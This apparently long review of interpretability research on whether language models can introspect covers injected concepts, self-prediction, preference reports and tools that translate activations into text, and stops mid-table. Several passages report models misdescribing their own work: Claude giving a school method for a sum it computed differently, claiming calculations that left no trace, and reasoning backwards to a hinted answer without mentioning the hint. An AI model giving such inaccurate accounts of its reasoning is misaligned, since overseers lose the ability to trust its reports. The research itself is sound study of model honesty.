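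*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applies this method to Gemma-3-27B. Besides attention, each layer of the model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text. The experimenters injected concepts at layer 37 of 62. When they replaced the layer 45 MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39% to 24%, a larger drop than for any other MLP after layer 37. Disabling attention in any single layer had little effect.

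The experimenters used transcoders to find out what the MLPs were computing. A transcoder is a separately trained network that approximates an MLP by combining many simpler features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text or pattern. The experimenters called two kinds of features "gates" and "evidence carriers".

Gates make the model more likely to answer "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and a strong injection suppresses them whether the experimenters add a pattern or subtract it. Restoring the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed activity into runs without an injection made the model claim to detect a thought on up to 25% of trials.

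Evidence carriers become active soon after the injection and suppress the gates. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers responds to changes in its own preferred direction. Some, such as a feature for geological terms that responded to "granite", match the planted concept. Others are more general and normally respond to interjections or informal transitions in text. When the experimenters removed the evidence carriers for the most important gate, its activity roughly doubled.

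An injection thus seems to produce a "yes" mainly by removing the default "no". Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" did not meaningfully affect detection. Restoring the gates lowered the model's accuracy at naming the concept only from 58% to 46%, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification.

This mechanism is more complicated than a single pathway from a disturbance to "yes", but it could work without representing the model's own state. Many of the gates normally respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so they may hold back "yes" to many kinds of questions. If Qwen has a similar mechanism, suppressing it might also explain why Qwen sometimes agreed about the hands and the cow.

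### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues studied attention heads directly rather than relying on a transcoder's approximation of the model. Their three models averaged 44% to 66% on a ten-position task that can be scored without using another model to judge the answers.

They found that different heads affected whether the model reported a change and which position it named. In the middle layers, they searched for the set of 32 heads with the greatest combined effect on whether the model named any position. These gate heads are about 3% to 4% of each model's heads. In one later layer, one or two router heads had the largest effect on whether the model named the right position.

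| Run and copied activations | Answer measured | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection, nothing copied | Any position | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| No injection, gate heads from an injected run | Any position | 42% | 69% | 63% |
| No injection, router heads from an injected run | Any position | 14% | 43% | 10% |
| Injection, nothing copied | "None" | 38% | 25% | 24% |
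| Injection, gate heads from a run without one | "None" | 82% | 61% | 81% |

The router heads' information about the position had little effect unless the gate heads also responded, but the gate heads could make the model report a change that had never happened.

Zou and colleagues then combined activations from two different injections. They started with a run without an injection, then copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at, say, the third word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at the seventh. The models named the position from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run on 3% to 5%. In another experiment, they injected a concept at one word and made the router heads attend to a different one. Qwen then named the new position on 63% of trials and the original on 2%. The effect was weaker in Gemma,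 which named the new position on 36% of trials and the original on 28%.

The gate heads also help explain why the models located some concepts better than others. In the comparisons that determine where these heads attend, the better-located concepts produced changes only 8% to 22% larger, but the heads responded to them 20% to 80% more strongly. A model can therefore fail to report a large change if its gate heads aren't sensitive to it.

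Attention hardly mattered in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, but the task there was different. When an injection affects only one of ten words, attention has to carry information from that word to the place where the model answers. If the injection continues throughout the reply, the disturbance is already there, and an MLP can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues didn't examine what the MLPs contribute to their task.

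### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, so the two explanations need not compete. They count the detection as introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, which exclude a direct translation of the change into words. They argue that the gate heads rule out such a translation, because information about the position doesn't by itself produce a report of it.

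That argument rules out a single pathway from the altered word to its label, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents its own state. A burglar alarm might have one circuit that triggers the siren and another that lights a lamp for the room with the open window. Disconnecting the siren circuit would silence the alarm even if the lamp still showed the right room, but the alarm wouldn't represent its own circuits.

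Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues want evidence of a dedicated capacity for self-monitoring. "Position 6" can be a grounded report of where the change was under either definition. It is still unclear whether the model has represented a change to its own state or only something odd about the sixth word. Zou and colleagues suggest testing whether the same attention heads respond to other kinds of changes and contribute to unprompted reports. These tests would address some of Singh and colleagues' concerns.

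### Which representations can reach words

A model can only report a state that is able to influence its words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic look for such states with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens takes an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual output and averages it over many contexts.

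Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes some information available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains inaccessible. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the reportable representations were in a band of intermediate layers.

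The lens shows which concepts can reach a model's words, but it doesn't show that the model represents its own state. An activation that makes "lightning" easy to write may represent only lightning. Still, the difference between what can and can't reach a model's words suggests why models might fail to report some changes. In the experiments on Claude described earlier, a small reportable part of each concept pattern produced almost all the correct names. If smaller models are similar, a change outside that part could disrupt them without giving them anything to name.

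### Why some small models succeed and others fail

Ferrara's models couldn't tell altered trials from sham trials, but Zou and colleagues' models, which were no larger, could. The studies seem to differ mainly in the concepts chosen, the strength and layer of the injection, and the type of intervention.

Zou and colleagues selected their 300 concepts in two rounds of tests, starting with nearly every eligible English word in each model's vocabulary. The final prompts contained different candidate words, so the models' success wasn't limited to particular lists. But the range from "trees" to "monuments" in Gemma-3-27B suggests that the choice of concepts can matter a lot.

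They also tuned the injection on a separate set of 1,000 words, trying eight strengths at every layer and keeping the most successful combination for each model. The added vector was three times as long as the original activation in Qwen, five times in Gemma and six times in Llama. They injected it right after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen, so almost the whole model could process the change. Ferrara's broader comparison used layers 8 to 31. Since Llama-3.1-8B couldn't locate later injections in Hahami and colleagues' study either, the difference in depth could explain part of the disagreement.

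Such an early and strong injection nearly replaces the model's representation of the word. The model may then be responding to something like an unreadable word in its input, which is close to Singh and colleagues' concern. Zou and colleagues tested a simpler version of this by putting the concept word in the prompt without an injection. The models found it on no more than 11% of trials, so they weren't just detecting an out-of-place word. But that test used a real word, and the altered activation may not resemble any word the model has processed.

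The type of intervention probably matters too. Zou and colleagues added patterns that the models produce when they process text about a concept, whereas Ferrara's alterations usually had no nameable content. Ferrara also notes that other parts of a network can compensate for a disabled component, which researchers call the Hydra effect. A change that looks large where the experimenter makes it may therefore have little effect later in the network.

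The form of the question is a less likely explanation, because Ferrara reached the same conclusion after asking the models whether anything had changed, where the change was and what kind of thing had changed. Probes could detect the alterations, so the information was available, but the models' attention heads may not have picked it up, just as the gate heads in Zou and colleagues' study responded weakly to some concepts.

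An experimenter could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time in Zou and colleagues' setup. Using unselected concepts would measure the effect of selection, and injecting at a later layer would measure the effect of depth. Setting the activation at one word to zero would show whether the model can locate a change that doesn't add a concept.

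## Reports about preferences, knowledge and reasoning

In ordinary use, someone might ask a chatbot why it recommended one flat over another, whether it really knows a date it has given, or how it worked out a sum. Whatever states lie behind the answers came from training or the conversation itself, so researchers can't check the answers against an injected concept and need another way to find out what the model should have said.

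### Inferring a setting from the text

Comșa and Shanahan's causal criterion means that Gemini's judgment of its own temperature can count as introspection, but not its account of how it wrote the elephant poem. They chose temperature because people have no such setting, so the model couldn't simply be imitating people's reports about themselves.

Parts of Gemini's account of writing the poem might still be true. Comșa and Shanahan note that its claim to have chosen a simple rhyme scheme could loosely describe how the rhyme in its first two lines influenced the later ones. Some models even plan their rhymes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was continuing the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its activations represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the next line. When researchers suppressed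 the "rabbit" concept, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. If Claude had said that it chose the rhyme first, it would have been right. But human poets often say this too, so the claim would be a grounded report only if Claude didn't also make it about rhymes it hadn't planned.

The clearest temperature results came when Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was low or high. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and concluded from this plain sentence that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that its temperature was high. The temperature affected the answer through the style of the sentence.

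In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that an outside reader could make the same inference. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading that led to their answer. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

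They also tested whether the inference is accurate. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2, and to say whether the temperature was high or low. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature of sentences that it and the other models had written at very low or very high temperatures. The judgments were no more accurate than guessing, and the models did no better on their own sentences than on other models'.

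This is a problem for the elephant example even on Comșa and Shanahan's own criterion. The temperature can influence the answer through the text, but in these tests the instruction to be factual or crazy had far more influence. However, we can learn little from these results about whether models have privileged access to other states. The temperature setting takes effect only after the last layer has produced its scores, so it affects the activations only through the words the model has already written. A model therefore couldn't have privileged access to its temperature, however good it was at introspection.

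### Predicting one's own answers

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which people can recognise without watching their own behaviour. A model's future answers are a better test case than its sampling temperature, because they depend on its activations and researchers can check the model's predictions by asking it the question.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they hadn't given. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and the researchers asked only for the second letter of its completion, the correct answer was "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

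Without training, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, on the same facts about Llama. On tasks that weren't in the training data, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

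Trained models could also partly predict how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task like this, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. After equivalent training to predict Llama, GPT-4o had an average error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama couldn't have learned the frequencies from them directly.

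In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. The researchers had not trained it to predict the new answers, so this is good evidence that its predictions depended on how it would currently answer.

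Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first computing "Fuji" internally and then extracting the "u". That would also explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. A whole review or story is too long to compute internally before writing it.

Song and colleagues define introspection more strictly than Comșa and Shanahan. They require a process that gives more reliable information about an AI's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Taken literally, this definition seems to exclude Binder and colleagues' result, because anyone who can prompt the model can ask it to complete "Near the summits of Mount" and read off the second letter of the completion. That would be more accurate than asking the model to predict the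 letter and would take no more computation. Song and colleagues still cite the result as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

A report can also be grounded without privileged access. If someone's stomach is rumbling loudly, everyone in the room can tell that they are hungry, but they may still be reporting what they feel when they say so. An advantage over outsiders is evidence that a report doesn't rest on public clues, but the lack of one doesn't show that the report is ungrounded.

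### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model might also predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu test this possibility in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

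The researchers compared what each model said about pairs of sentences with the probabilities it gave them. For "The dogs in the yard are loud" and "The dogs in the yard is loud", the measures would be

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), when asked which sentence is better.

If a model assigns the first sentence 20 times the probability of the second, its direct preference is ln 20, or about 3. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

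The researchers found no such advantage. A model's stated preferences matched another model's direct preferences better when the two models were more similar, but they matched its own direct preferences no better than this trend would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. The results were the same when the models had to choose the next word in news articles, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so they must have understood the task. They seem to have relied on general knowledge of grammar rather than on access to the probabilities they would assign.

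Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, or differences between the models, may explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage. The two studies are compatible if models don't normally have this ability but can acquire it through training. Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. Neither study compared a trained model with a near twin. A twin might predict the trained model's answers almost as well by working out its own, which would usually be the same. That would weaken the case for privileged access, but the trained model's predictions could still depend on its own state.

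### When the input gives the answer away

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues asked models about their activations more directly. They had a model read short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", then labelled each statement based on the model's activations. In one version, they trained a probe to identify ethical violations and labelled each statement by whether the activations scored high or low on the probe. They then showed the model a series of labelled statements and asked it to label a new one. The model often succeeded, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

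Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was relying on the meaning of the statements instead of its activations. Changing "loved" to "hated" in the example turns it into an ethical violation, and a model can detect this without examining its own activations. To test this, they randomly shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. Each statement still had a definite score on the new probe, which a model with access to its activations could in principle report, but the score no longer followed from the statement's meaning. Accuracy fell to about what the model would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

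Another version used the direction along which the activations varied most, regardless of what it represented. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the word vectors alone, before any layer of the model had processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifiers did as well as the model or better.

Singh and colleagues found much the same in a 2026 study of conflicting beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model that had learned that Paris was the capital of France received a text implying it was Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the activations favoured each city, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifier scored 50% and 55% from the words "France" and "Rome" alone,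 without any sign that a text had contradicted what the model had learned. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier could train on several hundred examples and the model received only 30.

These controls show that a model could have passed the original tests without access to its activations, but not that models lack such access. The test with shuffled labels may also have been unreasonably hard, since even models that can locate a planted concept usually fail when experimenters inject a random direction. Researchers therefore need a meaningful state that isn't evident from the input. They can create one by training a model to have preferences that nobody would guess.

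### A captain with unusual tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the preferences of 100 characters, each of whom chose between two versions of one kind of thing. Suppose one of them is Captain Nemo, who is buying a houseboat. (The real characters had weights for five attributes. Nemo has three, and all the numbers about him here are invented.) Each houseboat gets a score of

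60 × price + 80 × engine noise − 30 × age,

where each attribute runs from 0, the lowest value on offer, to 1, the highest. A boat with a price of 0.9, noise of 0.2 and age of 0.5 scores 54 + 16 − 15 = 55. A cheaper but much noisier boat, with values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, scores 18 + 72 − 3 = 87, so Nemo chooses that one.

The training data contained 50 choices by each character but none of the weights. After training, the researchers gave the model new pairs of options and estimated from its choices how heavily it weighted each attribute. They then asked the model to report these weights in separate conversations, where it couldn't see its choices. Guessing from common sense would have given wrong answers about Nemo, because most people prefer cheap, quiet boats.

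| | Price | Engine noise | Age | Correlation with the weights in its choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the training choices | +60 | +80 | −30 | |
| Weights estimated from the model's own choices | +55 | +78 | −35 | |
| A fairly accurate self-report | +40 | +90 | −10 | 0.95 |
| A common-sense guess | −80 | −60 | −40 | −0.75 |

Comparing the self-report with the model's own choices matters because training can teach the model the wrong weights. If the model describes those weights correctly, its report is still accurate.

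In the real experiment, the weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights in its choices, and GPT-4o-mini's had a correlation of 0.50. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain most of the accuracy.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to state the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

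Similar training also helped with characters the models had never learned about, for whom they relied on their own assumptions. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because developers care more about the preferences models already have than about invented ones. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results for the invented weights, because another model could probably guess many of these preferences from common sense. Part of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use a scale from −100 to 100.

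The main uncertainty is how the models arrived at the weights for the characters they had learned. They may have had some access to the preferences that guided their choices. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the 5,000 training choices may instead have taught them separately to choose noisy boats for Nemo and to say that he likes noise. The statement would then match the choices without depending on whatever produced them.

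### Where the preference is stored

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models to look for a connection between the choices and the reports. Their largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose well long before it could describe its preferences.

| Stage of training | Match between choices and the intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
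| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, a model might usually pick noisy boats for Nemo while reporting a negative weight for noise. At the later stage, its choices were only slightly better, but it could describe them well, even though it had received no training in self-report between the two stages.

The delay isn't universal. In the Gemma-4 models that Atkinson and colleagues also tested, either the two abilities improved together or the reports stayed inaccurate. When they let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before it answered, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. Perhaps it could work out its preferences by considering imaginary choices.

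To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, the researchers looked at where the preferences were stored. They had trained the model through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to each layer while the original weights stay fixed. When they removed the adapters one layer after another, the second checkpoint lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first. This suggested the preferences had moved toward the beginning of the network during training.

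They tested whether it matters which layers training changes by freezing some of them. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, reported its preferences badly when training could change all of them. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20, the model still learned to choose well and its reports were much more accurate. When training could change only the later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was near zero or negative, so the improvement wasn't simply because training changed fewer layers.

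Atkinson and colleagues propose that the model already has some mechanism for putting information into words, and that this mechanism can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough. Similarly, if a machine at the 38th station of an assembly line prints a list of parts, a part that workers fit at the 49th station will be in the finished product but not on the list.

These results are for the 32-billion-parameter model. Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models and trained each model on the preferences of one new character. One model in each pair started from the checkpoint that reported accurately and the other from the one that didn't. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the newly trained adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for both were in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones,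 layer 38 mattered most for the reports, but layer 49 mattered most for the choices.

To compare the two tasks across the whole adapter, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. If only two parts contributed, with scores of 3 and 4 for the choices and 4 and 3 for the reports, the similarity would be

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Atkinson and colleagues use a measure they call attribution similarity, which would be 0 if one part contributed only to the choices and the other only to the reports. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36.

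These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. So the accurate reports relied on many of the same parts as the choices, which makes it less likely that training had taught the two separately.

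The measure can't yet show whether a single model's report is grounded, because the scores of the two groups overlap. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within one model, attribution similarity correlated only weakly (0.20) with the accuracy of the reports. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which states the right weights through a mechanism unconnected with its choices. The overlap may reflect a real difference between accuracy and grounding, or the measure may just be noisy.

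### Knowing and recognising

Models also make claims about what they know. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer factual questions by default because a group of internal features promotes replying that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. Claude declined to answer a question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When researchers activated the features for known answers, it said that Batkin plays chess.

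Claude's "I don't know" therefore depends on its internal state, but that state is closer to not recognising a name than to lacking an answer. The two usually occur together, but when Claude recognises someone's name and knows nothing else about them, it may make up an answer. Singh and colleagues cite a 1997 study by the psychologist Asher Koriat, which found that people's judgments about their own memory can similarly come from cues such as familiarity instead of from the memory itself.

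Confidence ratings raise a related difficulty. If a model is right on 80% of the questions for which it gives 80% confidence, its ratings are accurate. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that accurate ratings require information about how likely the model's answers are to be correct, and not necessarily about how it produced them. The model may have learned that questions about obscure medieval treaties are hard, which any other model could also learn. Binder and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that tested whether models predict their own knowledge better than other models do. The results were mixed but generally positive.

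### Explaining a sum

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel computations. One estimated the rough size of the answer while the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding. Claude's explanation gives the method taught in school, which is a correct way to add 36 and 59 but an inaccurate description of what Claude did. The explanation is probably also ungrounded, because Claude would presumably have described the school method however it had computed the sum.

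Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is different. The model can use each written step in the next, so the steps may be part of the process they describe. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem. Its written reasoning included finding the square root of 64, and its activations also represented that step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the prompt included a hint about the final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

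The last case resembles a common test of written reasoning. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Plunkett and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, as evidence that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what guided the answer.

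A model that switches to C without mentioning the professor's hint has left out a cause of its answer, so its reasoning is at best incomplete. But mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is a grounded report, because the hint is in the prompt and a model might cite it even when it would have answered C anyway. If the reasoning is grounded, then when the hint has no effect, the model should either not mention it or say that it made no difference.

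Such tests also measure what a model volunteers, which may be less than it could report if asked. Binder and colleagues asked more directly, training models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, scored 76.5%, so Llama predicted its own behavior no better than an outside model did.

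### Stored self-knowledge and live monitoring

Models may have learned some of their accurate self-descriptions during training. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the fine-tuning data contained no such description. They also found that models trained to write insecure code said that their code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that pre-training may already have linked insecure code with text in which people admit to writing it. According to Lederman and Mahowald, later work by Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced this kind of self-description by adding a single vector to the activations. The vector might represent the model's own tendency, or it might just push the model toward both taking risks and talking about them.

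A report of something learned in the past can still be grounded. Someone who says they are allergic to penicillin is usually remembering a test result, not observing their immune system. They would say something else if the test had been negative, so their report depends on the allergy through the test. The report may be out of date, though, because an allergy can disappear without the person finding out.

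Developers could give a model the same kind of knowledge by measuring its behaviour and training it on the results. If they found that it favoured noisy boats for Nemo and trained it to say so, its statement would depend on the preference it had when they measured it. The statement would fail Lindsey's internality condition, because the information would have come through the developers, but it would still be a grounded report of how the model chose at the time.

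If training taught the choices and the statement separately, the statement wouldn't be a grounded report of the preference. The choices and the statement would both come from the same 50 examples, as a storm and a falling barometer both come from low pressure. The statement would match the preference, but changing the preference alone wouldn't change the statement. Similarly, a model's statement that it is a transformer isn't a grounded report if the model produces it only because its developers trained it to.

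Researchers can find out which of these a model is doing by changing its behaviour without retraining its self-descriptions. Binder and colleagues came closest to this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on Claude's answers, and GPT-4o's predictions about itself changed to match its new behaviour. If it had relied on stored facts about its old answers, its predictions would have stayed the same. But those predictions concerned single words and simple choices, which a model can compute on the spot. To run this test for Nemo, an experimenter would have to reverse the preference for noise that drives the model's choices, then ask the model for the weights again. Atkinson and colleagues did something similar by switching parts of the preference on and off, but they didn't replace one preference with another.

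Even if the reported weight changed sign, it might not describe a particular decision. Atkinson and colleagues ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but the model hasn't given a decision in that conversation and may not have made one internally. "Nemo likes noisy boats" could be a grounded report of how the model generally chooses for him, but "I gave noise a weight of 80 just now" would also require the model to have weighed the two boats before it answered.

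## Translating activations into text

When researchers ask a model about its internal state, its answer depends on whether it can detect the state and on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. Probes easily found changes in activations that the models in Ferrara's study couldn't report, but each probe tests for only one thing. Researchers can also copy an activation out of the model under study, called the target, and have a second model describe it in words.

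### Inserting an activation into another prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) translates activations into text without training anything. The method runs a model on one text, saves an activation, and inserts it in place of a word in a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X". The model then continues the second prompt, with the inserted activation as its only access to the first text. For the last word of "Alexander the Great", activations from early layers produced text about Great Britain, those from later layers produced text about the Great Depression, and those from still later layers produced text about Alexander. The model apparently needs several layers to identify which "Great" the text is about.

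The output can contain information that the activation did not. Suppose a researcher inserts the activation for "France" in place of X in "The capital of X is" and the model writes "Paris". The activation may have contained only the country, and the model may have worked out the capital afterwards.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method, inserting the activation before a request to summarise the previous message. They also estimate how much each word of the summary owes to the activation, much as the earlier measure compared a word's probability with and without a picture:

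relevancy = P(word | activation, text so far) − P(word | no activation, text so far).

In the summary "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", "Everest" should score high, while "attraction" may score low.

Models don't normally receive an activation from a middle layer in place of a word, so these untrained methods are often unreliable. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) therefore fine-tune a copy of the target to answer questions about activations. To make a training example, they tell the target to imagine it is a pirate, ask it what colour the sky is, and save its activations. The copy receives these with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and learns to answer "Like a pirate". In some examples, they leave out the activations for the pirate instruction, so the copy has to infer it from the activations for the question about the sky. When they hid a famous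 person's identity in the target's instructions, the trained copy's accuracy at identifying the person was more than 75 percentage points higher than SelfIE's.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expand this training to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about texts and predictions of the words before or after the activation. They call the resulting models activation oracles. In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. However, oracles often guess wrongly instead of expressing uncertainty.

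A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker, an oracle might answer yes just because the question makes that answer plausible. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem because researchers don't ask them specific questions.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that converts an input into a more compact form and one that tries to restore the input from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes autoencoders built for Anthropic's Claude models in which the input is an activation and the compact form is a passage of English. A verbalizer writes the passage, and a reconstructor converts it back into an activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is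 to the original, the better the passage scores, so nobody needs to know beforehand what the original contains.

Both networks start as copies of the target, which stays unchanged. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the words. It writes four or five short snippets, fewer than 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, which in most experiments is about two thirds of the way through the target. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

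A verbalizer that starts as a simple copy of the target writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model must be "thinking about" at each point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 reads only the text, so the verbalizer learns to describe activations from guesses about what a model would represent.

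After the warm start, the two networks train together to minimise

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. For the reconstructor, this is ordinary regression, in which each step adjusts its parameters to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because it chooses separate words and can't make one word slightly more like another. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

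Nothing about the error requires the description to be readable. If both networks came to use "teapot" for a half-finished list of dates, the reconstruction could be excellent and the description useless. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore include a penalty in the verbalizer's reward. Leaving out a logarithm that they apply to the error, it is

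reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the warm start).

The KL divergence, which earlier measured how much a model's answers changed with the picture, here measures how much the verbalizer's word probabilities have changed since the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty on this change. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the penalty preserves a style of writing but does not guarantee that the descriptions are true.

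Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

### How much of the activation survives

The researchers measure the quality of the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

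FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

Suppose there are only two activations, (4, 0) and (0, 2), so their mean is (2, 1).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
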